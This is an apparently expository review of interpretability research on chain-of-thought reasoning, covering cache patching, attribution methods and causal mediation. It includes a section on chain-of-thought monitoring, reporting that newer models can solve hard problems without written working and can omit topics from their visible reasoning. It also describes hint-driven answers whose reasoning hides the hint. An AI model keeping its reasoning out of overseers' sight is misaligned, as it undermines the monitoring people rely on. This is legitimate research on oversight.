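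A trained network can change a model's output through mechanisms that the model itself doesn't use. Im and colleagues therefore patched chosen positions in the original model with hidden states from the run under the other prompt. In Gemma, patching only the whitespace recovered 11.4% of the difference in output. In the DeepSeek model, patching only the question recovered 11.3%. Patching the question and the whitespace or punctuation together recovered 16.2% in Gemma and 19.3% in the DeepSeek model. These figures were 2.3 to 8.1 times those for the same number of randomly chosen positions.

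The effects on wording are often subtle. In one story, the author complains about a flight delay in front of the flight attendants. At a single indent in Gemma's response, Im and colleagues applied the correction that imitates removing the suggestion. The model then became more likely to write later about the attendants' poor "behavior" than their poor "service", and to say the author felt "unfairly" treated instead of "dismissed". Patching can also affect the verdict. In one of the DeepSeek model's responses, it moved up to 15 percentage points of probability from B to A, the two possible answers.

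More than 80% of the difference remained after patching, probably in part because the suggestion has its own entries in the cache. When the suggestion is in the prompt, every token of the response can attend to it directly, and the patch does not block this. The recovery figure also mixes two effects, since a patched state changes both the prediction at its own position and what later positions can use. Many continuations are possible at the start of a new line, so the suggestion may simply make the most difference there. The patches changed probabilities along a fixed response, so we can't conclude that 16% of Gemma's lost accuracy passed through these positions.

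Im and colleagues tested one suggestion on one kind of question, but their experiment shows that a suggestion can affect the probabilities of later words while the written reasoning stays exactly the same. It also shows that part of this effect passes through tokens with no meaning a reader could notice.

### Information that outlasts its source

In that experiment, the suggestion stayed in the cache. In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) tested whether information can survive after its own cache entries are gone. They ran five open models with a rolling cache of 512 positions. Each new token pushes out the oldest keys and values, and the software does not recompute the ones that remain. A state computed while an old token was still in the cache therefore keeps whatever it took from that token.

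For comparison, they gave the same models only the last 512 tokens and recomputed every state from scratch. Both conditions retain the same tokens, apart from a one-step difference at the edge of the window, but the stored states were computed from different histories.

Each prompt contained a one-token secret code, then neutral padding about trees, roads and weather, and finally a request for the code. DeLise and Cromelin counted an answer as right if the model gave the code a higher probability than any of three alternatives, so guessing would score 25%. In the third experiment, an instruction near the start gave only a marker, such as "<Q3>", and the code followed that marker up to 1,024 padding tokens later.

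| Model | Code just out of reach | Code 10 places outside the window | Code 32 to 256 places outside, and at least 512 padding tokens after the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% | Near chance | Near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% | Near chance | Near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 56% | Near chance |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 89% | 39.9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 96% | 62.9% |

The models answered almost perfectly when they had the whole prompt, but generally scored near chance when they had only the last 512 tokens and the code came before those tokens.

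The results for a code just outside the window are weaker evidence than they seem. The closing question is about ten tokens long, and the code left the cache only one step before the answer, so the models could have looked it up while processing almost all of the question. When the code was at least 32 positions outside the window, it had left the cache before the question began, so later states, mostly those at the padding tokens, must have carried it. Muse Glimmer was still right 95.4% of the time in this case when fewer than 512 padding tokens separated the instruction from the code. With 512 or more, the model also had to carry forward which marker mattered.

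The number of layers limits how far information can move in this way. For a window of $W$ positions and a model of $L$ layers, DeLise and Cromelin give a maximum distance of $L(W-1)$. With a 512-position window, a 32-layer model could reach back 16,352 positions, much farther than any distance tested. The Qwen models therefore probably failed because of what they had learned to store or retrieve, not because they had too few layers.

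The published designs of Mistral 7B and Muse Glimmer both use sliding windows, which may have taught the models to pass information along. The models also differ in size, training and numerical precision, so this comparison can't establish the cause. DeLise and Cromelin didn't trace which states carried the code, and the models read a supplied text instead of writing their own chain of reasoning. The results show that trained models can relay information this way, but not how often they do it while reasoning with a full cache.

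### Prepared for later, or left behind

Language models first learn by predicting the next token, so it isn't obvious why a state would contain anything that helps only with later ones. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two possible explanations for why states help with later tokens. In *pre-caching*, the model computes information for later predictions even though it doesn't help with the current one. Under the *breadcrumbs* hypothesis, the model computes only what helps with the current prediction, and the results happen to help later too.

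Training can produce pre-caching because the error at a later position also adjusts the computation at earlier ones. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ the weights as used at position $i$. The training gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

The terms with $j > i$ reward work at position $i$ that helps at position $j$. Wu and colleagues removed these terms and called the result myopic training. A myopic model can still attend to earlier states, but its training doesn't reward preparing those states for later use.

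They first built a task that requires preparation. At each step the model receives a random number $x_n$. With probability $p$, it must return the sum $\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i})$ over the previous ten numbers; otherwise it returns $x_n$. A two-layer model can do this well if it computes and stores each sine when the number arrives, but it has great trouble computing ten sines at once. With $p = 1$, the ordinarily trained model reached an error of 0.0074, while the myopic model's error was 1.26, no better than always answering zero. With $p = 0.01$, about 90% of the stored sines are never used, but the ordinary model's error was still far lower than the myopic model's, at 0.096 against 1.10.

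On natural language, myopic training did only slightly worse than ordinary training. A GPT-2 model with 124 million weights reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version with no access to earlier positions reached 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Breadcrumbs therefore explain most of what such a small model stores. Pre-caching became more important as model size increased, up to 2.8 billion weights. However, Wu and colleagues started the larger models from ordinary checkpoints, and all of these models trained on sequences of 64 tokens, which is too short for a long chain of reasoning.

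Later work supports both explanations, depending on the task. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), researchers trained a linear predictor to read upcoming tokens, up to five ahead, from the hidden state of Google's Gemma 2. The predictor relied less on features that looked pre-cached than on features useful for the immediate next token, which fits the breadcrumbs hypothesis. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on text from an artificial grammar held information mostly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths held much more about distant ones. In path-finding, a good first step depends on where the path must end, so looking further ahead helps.

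Planned rhymes are a similar case, made well known by Anthropic's 2025 work on tracing circuits. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent example. At the end of a couplet's first line, the model's hidden state already represents a candidate for the last word of the second line, and the model writes towards that word. The plan could reach the second line through the cache, or the model could work out the rhyme again at each later word, since the first line is still in the text. Finding the plan at the line break doesn't establish which of these happens.

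These experiments leave out the models we most want to know about, those trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning. Such training rewards an early token for a success thousands of tokens later, so it may well encourage more preparation. Testing this would require repeating Wu and colleagues' comparison on those models.

### Changing and reading the cache directly

If stored states influence later reasoning, a single edit to them should have lasting effects. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky and Mirza, 2025) changed the stored keys and values once, using directions taken from examples of step-by-step reasoning. Earlier steering methods had to repeat their edit throughout the response. After the single edit, small models wrote out explicit steps and did better on reasoning tests, without further training or any change to the prompt. Other directions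 changed the style of the reasoning, for example from stepwise to analogical.

The lasting effect may not come entirely through the cache. Once an edit has led a model to write its first reasoning step, that step is in the text and makes further reasoning steps more likely. To separate the effect of the cache from that of the text, a researcher would have to hold the words fixed after the edit, as Im and colleagues did.

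An unedited cache also holds information about how the reasoning is going. In *KV-PRM*, Kuang, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer to judge partial solutions to mathematics problems by processing a single extra token that attends to the cache from the original run. The scorer did as well as one that reread the whole text, and often better, with up to 5,000 times less computation. In an ordinary run, the cache can't contain more information than the text, although Kuang and colleagues argue that it does. It does hold results that are already computed and ready to use. The scorer's success does not show that the model uses the same information to choose its next words.

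### How much can a reader get from the text?

There is a good case that readers miss less than these experiments suggest. In arithmetic, the written numbers usually carry the intermediate results. Pan and colleagues report a survey of 20 benchmarks in which writing out a chain of thought helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic. Where the written steps raise accuracy a lot, the model must be using them, or at least the extra forward passes it runs to write them. In the moral disputes that Im and colleagues tested, by contrast, the reasoning may do more to justify a verdict than to work one out.

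Models also have trouble keeping many intermediate results without writing them down. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) studied a three-layer model trained to compute chains of multiplications and additions modulo 50, using six internal vectors in place of written steps. When the chain had two or three steps, they could read all the intermediate results from the model's states. With four or more, they could reliably read only the last one or two results.

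A model does not always use a result that can be read from its internal states. In the two-step task, the intermediate result could be read at all six internal positions. Liang and Pan corrupted an early input and then copied in states from a correct run. Copying at the first internal position restored the right answer in about 80% of cases, and copying in the earlier layers at the second position restored it in about 70%. Copying at later positions never restored it.

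Karvonen and colleagues make the strongest case for reading the text. They built an automated system that looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt, and samples new responses to see whether the behaviour changes. They gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original transcript and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs, Opus could also use one of three tools that describe activations in words, including one based on sparse autoencoder features. None of the tools improved its predictions for either model they studied.

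These tests used responses without a chain of thought, but the result was the same when Karvonen and colleagues turned reasoning on in Qwen3-8B. They measured how often Opus ranked an edit that changes the behaviour above one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. From the transcript alone, Opus scored 0.87 with reasoning on and 0.81 in the main tests. It scored 0.78 on the cases where the transcript left it unsure, and the tools still didn't help.

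The tools failed because their output hardly ever linked the relevant part of the prompt to the behaviour, though it usually mentioned both. In cases where that part of the prompt did cause the behaviour, one tool reported this only 0.6% of the time. Hidden states may not contain this link in any readable form, or the tools may not be good enough to extract it.

This result does not contradict the experiment with suggestions. Karvonen and colleagues allowed the tools only to read activations. They excluded patching because it comes close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict. Im and colleagues did use patching, but they already knew that the suggestion changed the output and wanted to find where the effect travelled. Deleting a suggestion and sampling new responses is simpler and more reliable than either approach if the only question is whether the suggestion matters.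 Internal methods are needed most when there is no text to delete, such as when a model's activations represent that it may be undergoing a test but its written reasoning doesn't mention this.

Karvonen and colleagues also found clear cases in which the written reasoning leaves out the cause of the model's output. They asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and explained in its reasoning that the show was a big hit. When they moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30. Another prompt asked for an alternate history with Woodrow Wilson as a fascist dictator. The model wrote the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses, and in 27 of 30 its reasoning did not discuss how to portray him. With a fictional name in place of Wilson's, the peace-seeking version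 appeared only 3 times. Karvonen and colleagues identified both causes, the show's position in the list and Wilson's name, by editing the prompts, without looking at any hidden states.

### Reasoning that newer models do not write down

Developers read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that this can work far better than looking only at a model's actions and outputs. The usefulness of this monitoring depends on how much of their reasoning models need to write down.

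That amount appears to be falling. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected. In one test, AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

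This ability seems to come partly from better training before a model learns to reason. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links it to how well the model predicts text at that stage, and to some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can instead make it easier for a model to control what its chain of thought contains. AISI found that recent models are better at leaving out a topic when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

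OpenAI calls these measures imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor. They show what models can do when someone forbids them to write out their reasoning or asks them to leave something out. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem in its hidden states may still write out every step when allowed to. AISI gives no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

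## Why can an explanation of a single step miss effects that build up?

Suppose a model finishes the pizza problem with "32 + 16 = 48. The answer is 48", and we want to know what produced the last number. The usual approach is to run the model over the finished chain and divide that token's score among the earlier tokens or hidden states. This may give no credit to a component that mattered a great deal, because it keeps the text fixed and explains only one token rather than the outcome. Some versions also miss a cause if a backup would produce the same effect without it, and any version misses small effects if the researcher keeps only the large ones.

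### What a standard attribution holds fixed

Integrated gradients is one of the most common methods. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It starts from a baseline input $x'$, such as a zero embedding, moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and adds up the gradient along the way. If $F$ is the output we want to explain, the share of input $i$ is

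$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha, \qquad \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

The second equation, called completeness, means the shares add up to the whole change in output. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), programs usually approximate the integral with 20 to 300 steps. The formula also works for hidden states.

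Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the answer token's logit and passes it back through the network. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that the relevance of the neurons in each layer adds up to that logit. For example, if a neuron with a relevance of 10 received 6 from one input and 4 from another, it passes 6 back to the first and 4 to the second.

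Both methods account for the whole score, but only for the score of "48" at the end of a finished chain. If the baseline blanks out the 16 in the question, the chain still contains "2 × 16 = 32", and the model can still copy 48 from the last line. The 16 in the question therefore gets little credit, even though a different number there would have led to a different chain. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* and found that reasoning tokens get most of the credit.

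Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, say we can study influence in a chain at the level of the model's internals, of all the chains it might write, or of one fixed chain. An attribution for the final 48 belongs to the last level, even if it credits neurons. Li and colleagues criticise integrated gradients and relevance propagation because these methods identify the components relevant to a single step but don't assign credit for the outcome across the chain.

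### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis, a statistical method, precisely describes what a fixed chain leaves out. It separates a cause's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) applies the method to AI agents, crediting Robins and Greenland with the idea and Pearl with the formal definition.

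The total effect is how much the result changes if we change the cause and let everything after it respond. The direct effect is how much the result changes if we change the cause but hold the mediators at their original values. The indirect effect is the part that passes through the mediators. Mahale calculates it as the total effect minus the direct effect. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) defines it as how much the result changes if we leave the cause alone and give the mediators the values they would have had after the change. The two calculations can differ if the cause changes how the mediators affect the result.

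In Mahale's example, an agent retrieves some information and then calls a tool. Each action has a value of 0 or 1. The tool call copies the retrieval's value 90% of the time and takes the opposite value otherwise, and the result is the average of the two values. In one run both were 1, so the result was 1. Redrawing the retrieval at random lowers the result by 0.50 on average if the tool call can change in response, but by only 0.25 if the tool call is held at 1. An analysis that fixed the later step would therefore miss half of the effect.

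The total effect also depends on whether the program reuses the original random draws. Before the retrieval, Mahale's agent takes another step that affects nothing. If the program tests this step and makes fresh draws for everything after it, the step also seems to lower the result by 0.50, because the program redraws the retrieval too. If the program reuses the original draws, the step scores exactly zero. But a step that matters can also score zero. In about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieval. Changing the retrieval then moves the two halves of the result in opposite directions, so the total effect of the decisive step is zero.

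For a hidden state in the middle of a chain, the mediators are the later tokens and the stored keys and values. The state has no other way to reach the final answer, so its whole effect on the answer is indirect. To split it into the two routes, let $h$ be the original state and $\tilde h$ an edited one. Let $w$ be the reasoning that the model originally wrote after that point, and $\tilde w$ what it writes after the edit with the same random draws. If $Y(h, w)$ is the probability of a right answer given that state and that text, then

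$$\underbrace{Y(\tilde h, \tilde w) - Y(h, w)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{Y(\tilde h, w) - Y(h, w)}_{\text{through the cache}} + \underbrace{Y(\tilde h, \tilde w) - Y(\tilde h, w)}_{\text{through the text}}$$

Fixed-text analysis can measure only the cache term. Pasting $\tilde w$ into a fresh run discards the edited cache, so it measures $Y(h, \tilde w)$ instead.

### The text cannot change

In the earlier example, a model picks method A with probability 0.6, and it succeeds 90% of the time with method A and 30% of the time with method B. Suppose a sparse autoencoder feature adds 1 to the logit of method A and does nothing else. Without this feature, the model would pick method A about 36% of the time, and its success rate would fall from 66% to 51%. But once the model has written that it will use method A, removing the feature no longer affects the answer. A fixed-text attribution therefore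 assigns the feature no effect, even though the feature raises the success rate by 15 percentage points.

The fixed text may also be text the model would hardly ever have written after the change. In Mahale's example, when a redraw changes the retrieval, the agent would make the original tool call only one time in ten. Mahale therefore recommends reporting this figure next to the direct effect and treating the indirect effect as a rough bound when the figure is low. The problem is likely to be worse in a long chain. For example, if an edit would have led the model to use method B, the fixed text still works through method A line by line.

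Some methods leave out even more because they connect each generated token directly to the prompt. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) criticise these methods for ignoring the influence of generated tokens on one another.

### One token is not the outcome

An attribution for the final 48 mostly explains how the model copied the number from the line above. If the chain had reached 52 by mistake, the model would probably have copied 52 the same way, with a similar attribution. So the attribution can't explain why the answer was right.

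A correct answer can also be written in many ways. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, note that a model can write the same answer as $-10 \le x \le 1$ or as $x \in [-10, 1]$. They therefore could not use token probabilities directly, so they sampled answers and checked whether they were equivalent to the right one.

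Some effects appear only across many chains. Suppose a feature makes a model check its work, a fifth of its chains contain an error, and the check catches half of those errors. The feature raises accuracy by 10 percentage points, but in nine chains out of ten the answer would have been the same without it. An accurate explanation of the answer in any of those chains would attribute nothing to the feature. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that an ablation or a patch supports claims about the chosen measure on the tested prompts. If the measure is one token's log-probability, the result is not yet evidence about accuracy.

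### Backups hide each other

If two rocks hit a bottle at once and either alone would have broken it, philosophers call the break overdetermined. If we test for causes by removing one rock at a time, neither seems to matter, because the other still breaks the bottle. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that such causes are very common in neural networks and that interventions on single components systematically miss them. Developers can remove much of a trained network without losing much performance, which suggests that many parts have substitutes.

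The blog post *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* describes a similar case in reasoning. A model looks at three earlier values and writes the most common one. If all three agree, removing any one of them changes little, because the other two still form a majority. Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging what a value adds over all the sets of other values that might be present:

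$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ values, and $v(S)$ is the result when only the values in $S$ are present. In a vote of three, a value changes the result only if exactly one of the others is present. The formula gives this case a total weight of 1/3, so each value gets a third of the credit.

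Integrated gradients can also handle this case. We can write the vote as a smooth function, $F = x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 - 2x_1x_2x_3$, where each $x$ runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). With all three present, the gradient is zero, so an ordinary gradient gives the same misleading result as removing one value. But integrating the gradient along the path from zero gives each value $\int_0^1 (2\alpha - 2\alpha^2)\,d\alpha = 1/3$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes path methods as the continuous analogue of Shapley values, which fits this result.

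Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation, because each extra number doubles the subsets to test. Thirty numbers have about a billion subsets, although sampling can give an estimate. The blog post also replaced digits with underscores, which produces text that the model would rarely see. No attribution over existing text can find a backup that the model would write only if something went wrong.

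The same post gives some evidence that models do have such backups. Its experiment changed one random number by up to 3 in correct GPT-4 solutions to grade-school word problems, deleted everything after that number, and let the model continue. The final answer was still right in 68% of cases, and in 65% of cases among problems that GPT-4 could solve only with a chain of thought. The model may have treated the changed number as a typo or worked out the right value internally. In either case, the original number could have been useful even though changing it usually didn't make the final answer wrong.

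### Steps that matter together

Nikankin and colleagues looked for sets of steps that are important together. They studied five open reasoning models on two collections of mathematics problems. They kept only the problems that the model solved with a chain of thought and usually failed without one. A step, roughly one sentence, counts as important if the model can't get the right answer without it. To find these steps, they searched for the shortest part of each chain that passes two tests.

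The first test, sufficiency, is the share of right answers when the model sees only the chosen steps and has to answer at once. It must be right in at least four of five samples. The second, attainability, measures how naturally the shortened chain follows from the problem:

$$\mathrm{Attainability}(T) = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(T \mid x) - \mathrm{PPL}(o \mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(\sigma a^* \mid x) - \mathrm{PPL}(o \mid x)}$$

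$\mathrm{PPL}$ is perplexity, which is higher for text to which the model assigns lower probability. $T$ is the shortened chain, $x$ is the problem, $o$ is the full chain, and $\sigma a^*$ is a bare statement of the right answer. The full chain scores 1 and the bare answer scores 0. A shortened chain must score at least 0.8 to pass. Without this test, the single sentence "The answer is 25" would count as a complete chain of reasoning.

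They first cut each chain at the earliest point where the model could already answer, then removed steps one by one as long as the remaining steps passed both tests. When they used gradients to choose which steps to remove, an average of 18% to 31% of the steps before the cut remained, depending on the model and the problems.

They then trained probes to tell core steps from clearly removable ones using the hidden states at each step. The probes were right 80% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which judged the same kind of steps from the written chain, was right at most 60% of the time. Because the hidden states at a step contain no information from later tokens, the probes can predict whether the step will matter before the model has written the steps that depend on it.

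These accuracies are probably a little too high, because Nikankin and colleagues left out steps of intermediate importance and reported the best result over 30 rounds of training. As with any probe, the information it detects may not be information the model uses.

In an appendix, they report changing one step while leaving the rest of the chain in place. They deleted the step, replaced it with filler, paraphrased it, or replaced its activations with averages from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, none of these changes meaningfully affected whether the model could answer. They attribute this to redundancy, which fits their other results. If two steps do the same job, removing either one alone is harmless, but once one is gone, the other becomes essential. The unchanged text probably contributed too. If a model works out 32 in one sentence and uses it in the next, deleting the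 first sentence still leaves the 32 in the second.

A single step matters much more when the chain has no backup for it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, had Qwen3-4B follow two to six links between invented names and write down each name it reached. They replaced the hidden states at one written name with those from a run that had a different name there, then let the model continue. The answer changed to the one implied by the other name in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they made the same replacement at random positions. Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller model, relied less on its written steps, especially in long chains. Its answer changed this way in 68% of cases with two links and 30% with six.

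Changing the name in the text and letting the model continue gave a higher figure for Qwen3-4B, 88.2%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the model's answer depends on the written steps. But the patch was at layer 8, which left the original name in the text and its keys and values in the lower layers. The model therefore had evidence for both names after the patch but for only one after the text edit, which could explain at least part of the difference.

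### Many small pushes

Suppose 30 steps in a chain each make a right answer slightly more likely. It is convenient to measure this in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are zero for an even chance. If each step adds 0.1, then

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.1}} \approx 0.525, \qquad p_{30} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-3}} \approx 0.953$$

One step raises a 50% chance to 52.5%, and all 30 steps together raise it to about 95%. A researcher who ignores effects below five percentage points would discard every step and conclude that nothing in the chain mattered.

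Sampling would not easily reveal these effects either. With 100 rollouts with the step and 100 without it, the standard error of the difference is about seven percentage points, nearly three times the effect of one step. The researcher would need about 3,200 rollouts in each group for the effect to reach two standard errors. If the other 29 steps are in place, removing the remaining one lowers the chance only from 95.3% to 94.8%, and the researcher would need about 17,000 rollouts in each group.

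Adding up the steps' separate effects doesn't give the right total. Testing each of the thirty steps alone, starting from an even chance, gives effects that sum to 75 percentage points. Removing each step alone from the full chain gives a sum of only 14. The thirty steps together actually contribute 45 points. Shapley values would give the correct sum, with 1.5 points for each step.

This calculation assumes that each push adds 0.1 to the log-odds whatever the others do. The total would be smaller if the model later corrected some of the pushes, and larger if early pushes made later ones stronger. The calculation also assumes that all the pushes point the same way, since 15 in each direction would leave the chance at 50%.

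Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found a pattern like this in the effect of hints. They gave a DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint that suggested a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". For each of 40 questions, they picked a chain that ended in the suggested answer without mentioning the hint. They put the first sentence of the chain, then the first two, and so on, into a prompt with no hint, and had the model finish each partial chain 100 times. As they included more sentences, the share of completions that gave the suggested answer usually rose gradually, with no jump at any one sentence.

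The rise itself is weak evidence, because they chose chains that ended in the suggested answer. The chance of that answer has to rise towards the end of any such chain, with or without a hint. The slowness of the rise is more informative. Measuring how much of the rise came from the hint would require comparing these chains with ones that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. Another result avoids this selection problem because it covers all the chains they collected. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when there was a hint, which gave the model fewer chances to reconsider.

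Chang (2026), in *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)*, found that influence was more concentrated. Chang divided chains into 16-token pieces and measured how much each piece affected the model at eight uncertain points. In four small models, the top 5% of pieces accounted for 23% to 28% of the total influence. A short list of only those pieces would still leave out about three quarters of it.

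### Which designs capture which routes?

| Design | Example | Influence through the text | Influence through the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-text attribution or patching | Im and colleagues patch activations along a fixed response | No | Yes |
| Masking attention at one position | Chang blocks one position from reading an earlier piece | No | Only what that position reads directly |
| Editing text and resampling | *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* changes a number | Yes | Not separately, since the cache changes with the words |
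| Moving text to another prompt and resampling | Macar and colleagues remove the hint | Yes | No, since the new run computes its own cache |
| Editing activations and resampling | Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patch a written name | Yes | Yes, above the edited layer |

Masking is the narrowest of these designs. Chang blocks attention from one position to an earlier piece of text in every layer, but other hidden states may already contain information from that piece, which the mask doesn't remove. A piece can therefore score near zero when its content still reaches the same position through a later sentence.

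Editing a model's activations can change later tokens through two routes: the cached activations and the text the model generates after the edit. Making the edit and resampling the text measures only the combined effect of both routes. Repeating the edit with the text held fixed measures the effect through the cache, and subtracting this from the combined effect gives the effect through the text.

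Resampling a step can also miss its effect. Mahale points out that when a model is certain of its choice, every resample gives the same action, so the measured effect is exactly zero even if the choice fully determined the outcome. A zero of this kind means the effect was not measured, so Mahale also records how often resampling changed the action.

### When is a single-step explanation enough?

A single-step explanation is enough if the model answers in one token without a chain of thought. It also works for questions about a single chain as written, such as which earlier line a wrong number came from.

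Wei and colleagues designed their method for such questions. They remove each sentence of the prompt and chain in turn and measure how the log-probability of every later sentence changes. For a prompt and chain totaling 100 sentences, this takes about 100 forward passes because the model doesn't generate any text. Resampling 100 times from each sentence would take 10,000 rollouts. Removing one sentence at a time can still miss its effect when another sentence backs it up, so a second version of the method also removes some pairs.

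A single-step explanation can also be enough once a researcher has found the token that decided the outcome. In the two-method example, that token is the choice of method A. A single-step attribution for that token would credit the feature that favoured method A. Since this feature had no other effect, we could then calculate its contribution to the success rate from the values of the two methods.

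## Can an answer be traced back through the reasoning to its sources?

When a model reads a long document and reasons at length before answering a question, a user may want to know which sentences of the document the answer came from. Ordinary attribution methods mostly trace the answer to the last lines of the reasoning. Several research groups have tried to trace it further back by keeping the reasoning exactly as the model wrote it and passing credit from the answer to the reasoning, then from the reasoning to the prompt. On some tasks, these newer methods find the relevant parts of the prompt far more often than older ones. They explain why this particular text was likely, which is a narrower question than why the model reached its answer.

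### Reasoning tokens absorb the credit

Pan and colleagues, who developed a method called FlashTrace, began with a retrieval task from RULER, a benchmark for long prompts. The prompt scatters assignments such as "X1 = 5" and "X2 = X1" through irrelevant text, and the model has to follow them to a final value. Qwen-3 8B solved the task twice, once answering immediately and once reasoning first. When they traced each answer back, the share of credit on reasoning tokens rose from about 80% to over 90%. (The immediate answer had no explicit reasoning, so the 80% presumably went to earlier words of the answer itself.)

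They also measured a recovery rate, the share of relevant prompt tokens that appear in the top tenth of the ranking. It fell from 26% without reasoning to 9% with it. A random ranking would recover about 10%, so with reasoning the attribution was no better than chance at finding sources. The ranking excluded the model's own tokens, so reasoning tokens could not have caused the drop by taking the top places. The credit that still reached the prompt also went to the wrong parts of it.

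These figures only illustrate the problem, because they come from a single example and the paper is inconsistent about which attribution method produced them. We should still expect an effect in this direction, since a model often copies its answer from the line above. To trace the answer back to the prompt, we also have to ask why the model wrote that line.

The obvious way to trace an answer to its sources is to attribute it to the reasoning tokens, then attribute each of those tokens in turn. With $M$ reasoning tokens and $N$ tokens of text in total, this requires on the order of $M \times N$ comparisons between vectors, which can take hours for long chains.

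### How FlashTrace works

FlashTrace relies on the fact that a hidden state is a sum, to which earlier tokens contribute through attention. To score a contribution $z$ to a state $y$, Pan and colleagues use a proximity measure from earlier work:

$$\mathrm{Prox}(z, y) = \max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - z\rVert_1\bigr)$$

Here $\lVert y\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of $y$. The score is the amount by which this sum would shrink without the contribution. If $y = (3, 1)$ and $z = (2, 0)$, the sum falls from 4 to 2, so the score is 2. A contribution scores zero if removing it would make the sum larger, as with $z = (-2, 0)$. The score is calculated from a single run, without removing the contribution and running the model again.

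The saving in time comes from scoring a whole span of target tokens at once. Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be the attention that target token $i$ pays to source token $j$, and let $v_j$ be the vector that the source passes on. This vector is the same for every target, so it can come out of the sum:

$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

If two target tokens attend to a source with weights 0.2 and 0.3, the program multiplies the source's vector once, by 0.5. It then compares this combined contribution with the sum of the target states. This reduces the number of vector operations from $M \times N$ to $N$. The program still adds up $M \times N$ attention weights, but each weight is a single number, while each vector has about 4,000 coordinates.

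This shortcut changes the result slightly because the program adds the contributions before it applies the proximity measure. If a source contributes $(2, 0)$ to one target and $(-2, 0)$ to another, the two cancel and the source gets no credit. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this risk but did not see it harm their results.

To get past the reasoning, FlashTrace works in hops. Hop 0 traces the answer and gives each earlier token a share of the credit. Hop 1 takes the reasoning tokens as its target, weighted by the shares they have just received, and traces those. If $\rho_0$ is the total share on reasoning tokens after hop 0, the final credit for the prompt is

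$$w_{\text{final}} = w^{(0)}_{\text{prompt}} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)}_{\text{prompt}} + \rho_0\rho_1\, w^{(2)}_{\text{prompt}} + \dots$$

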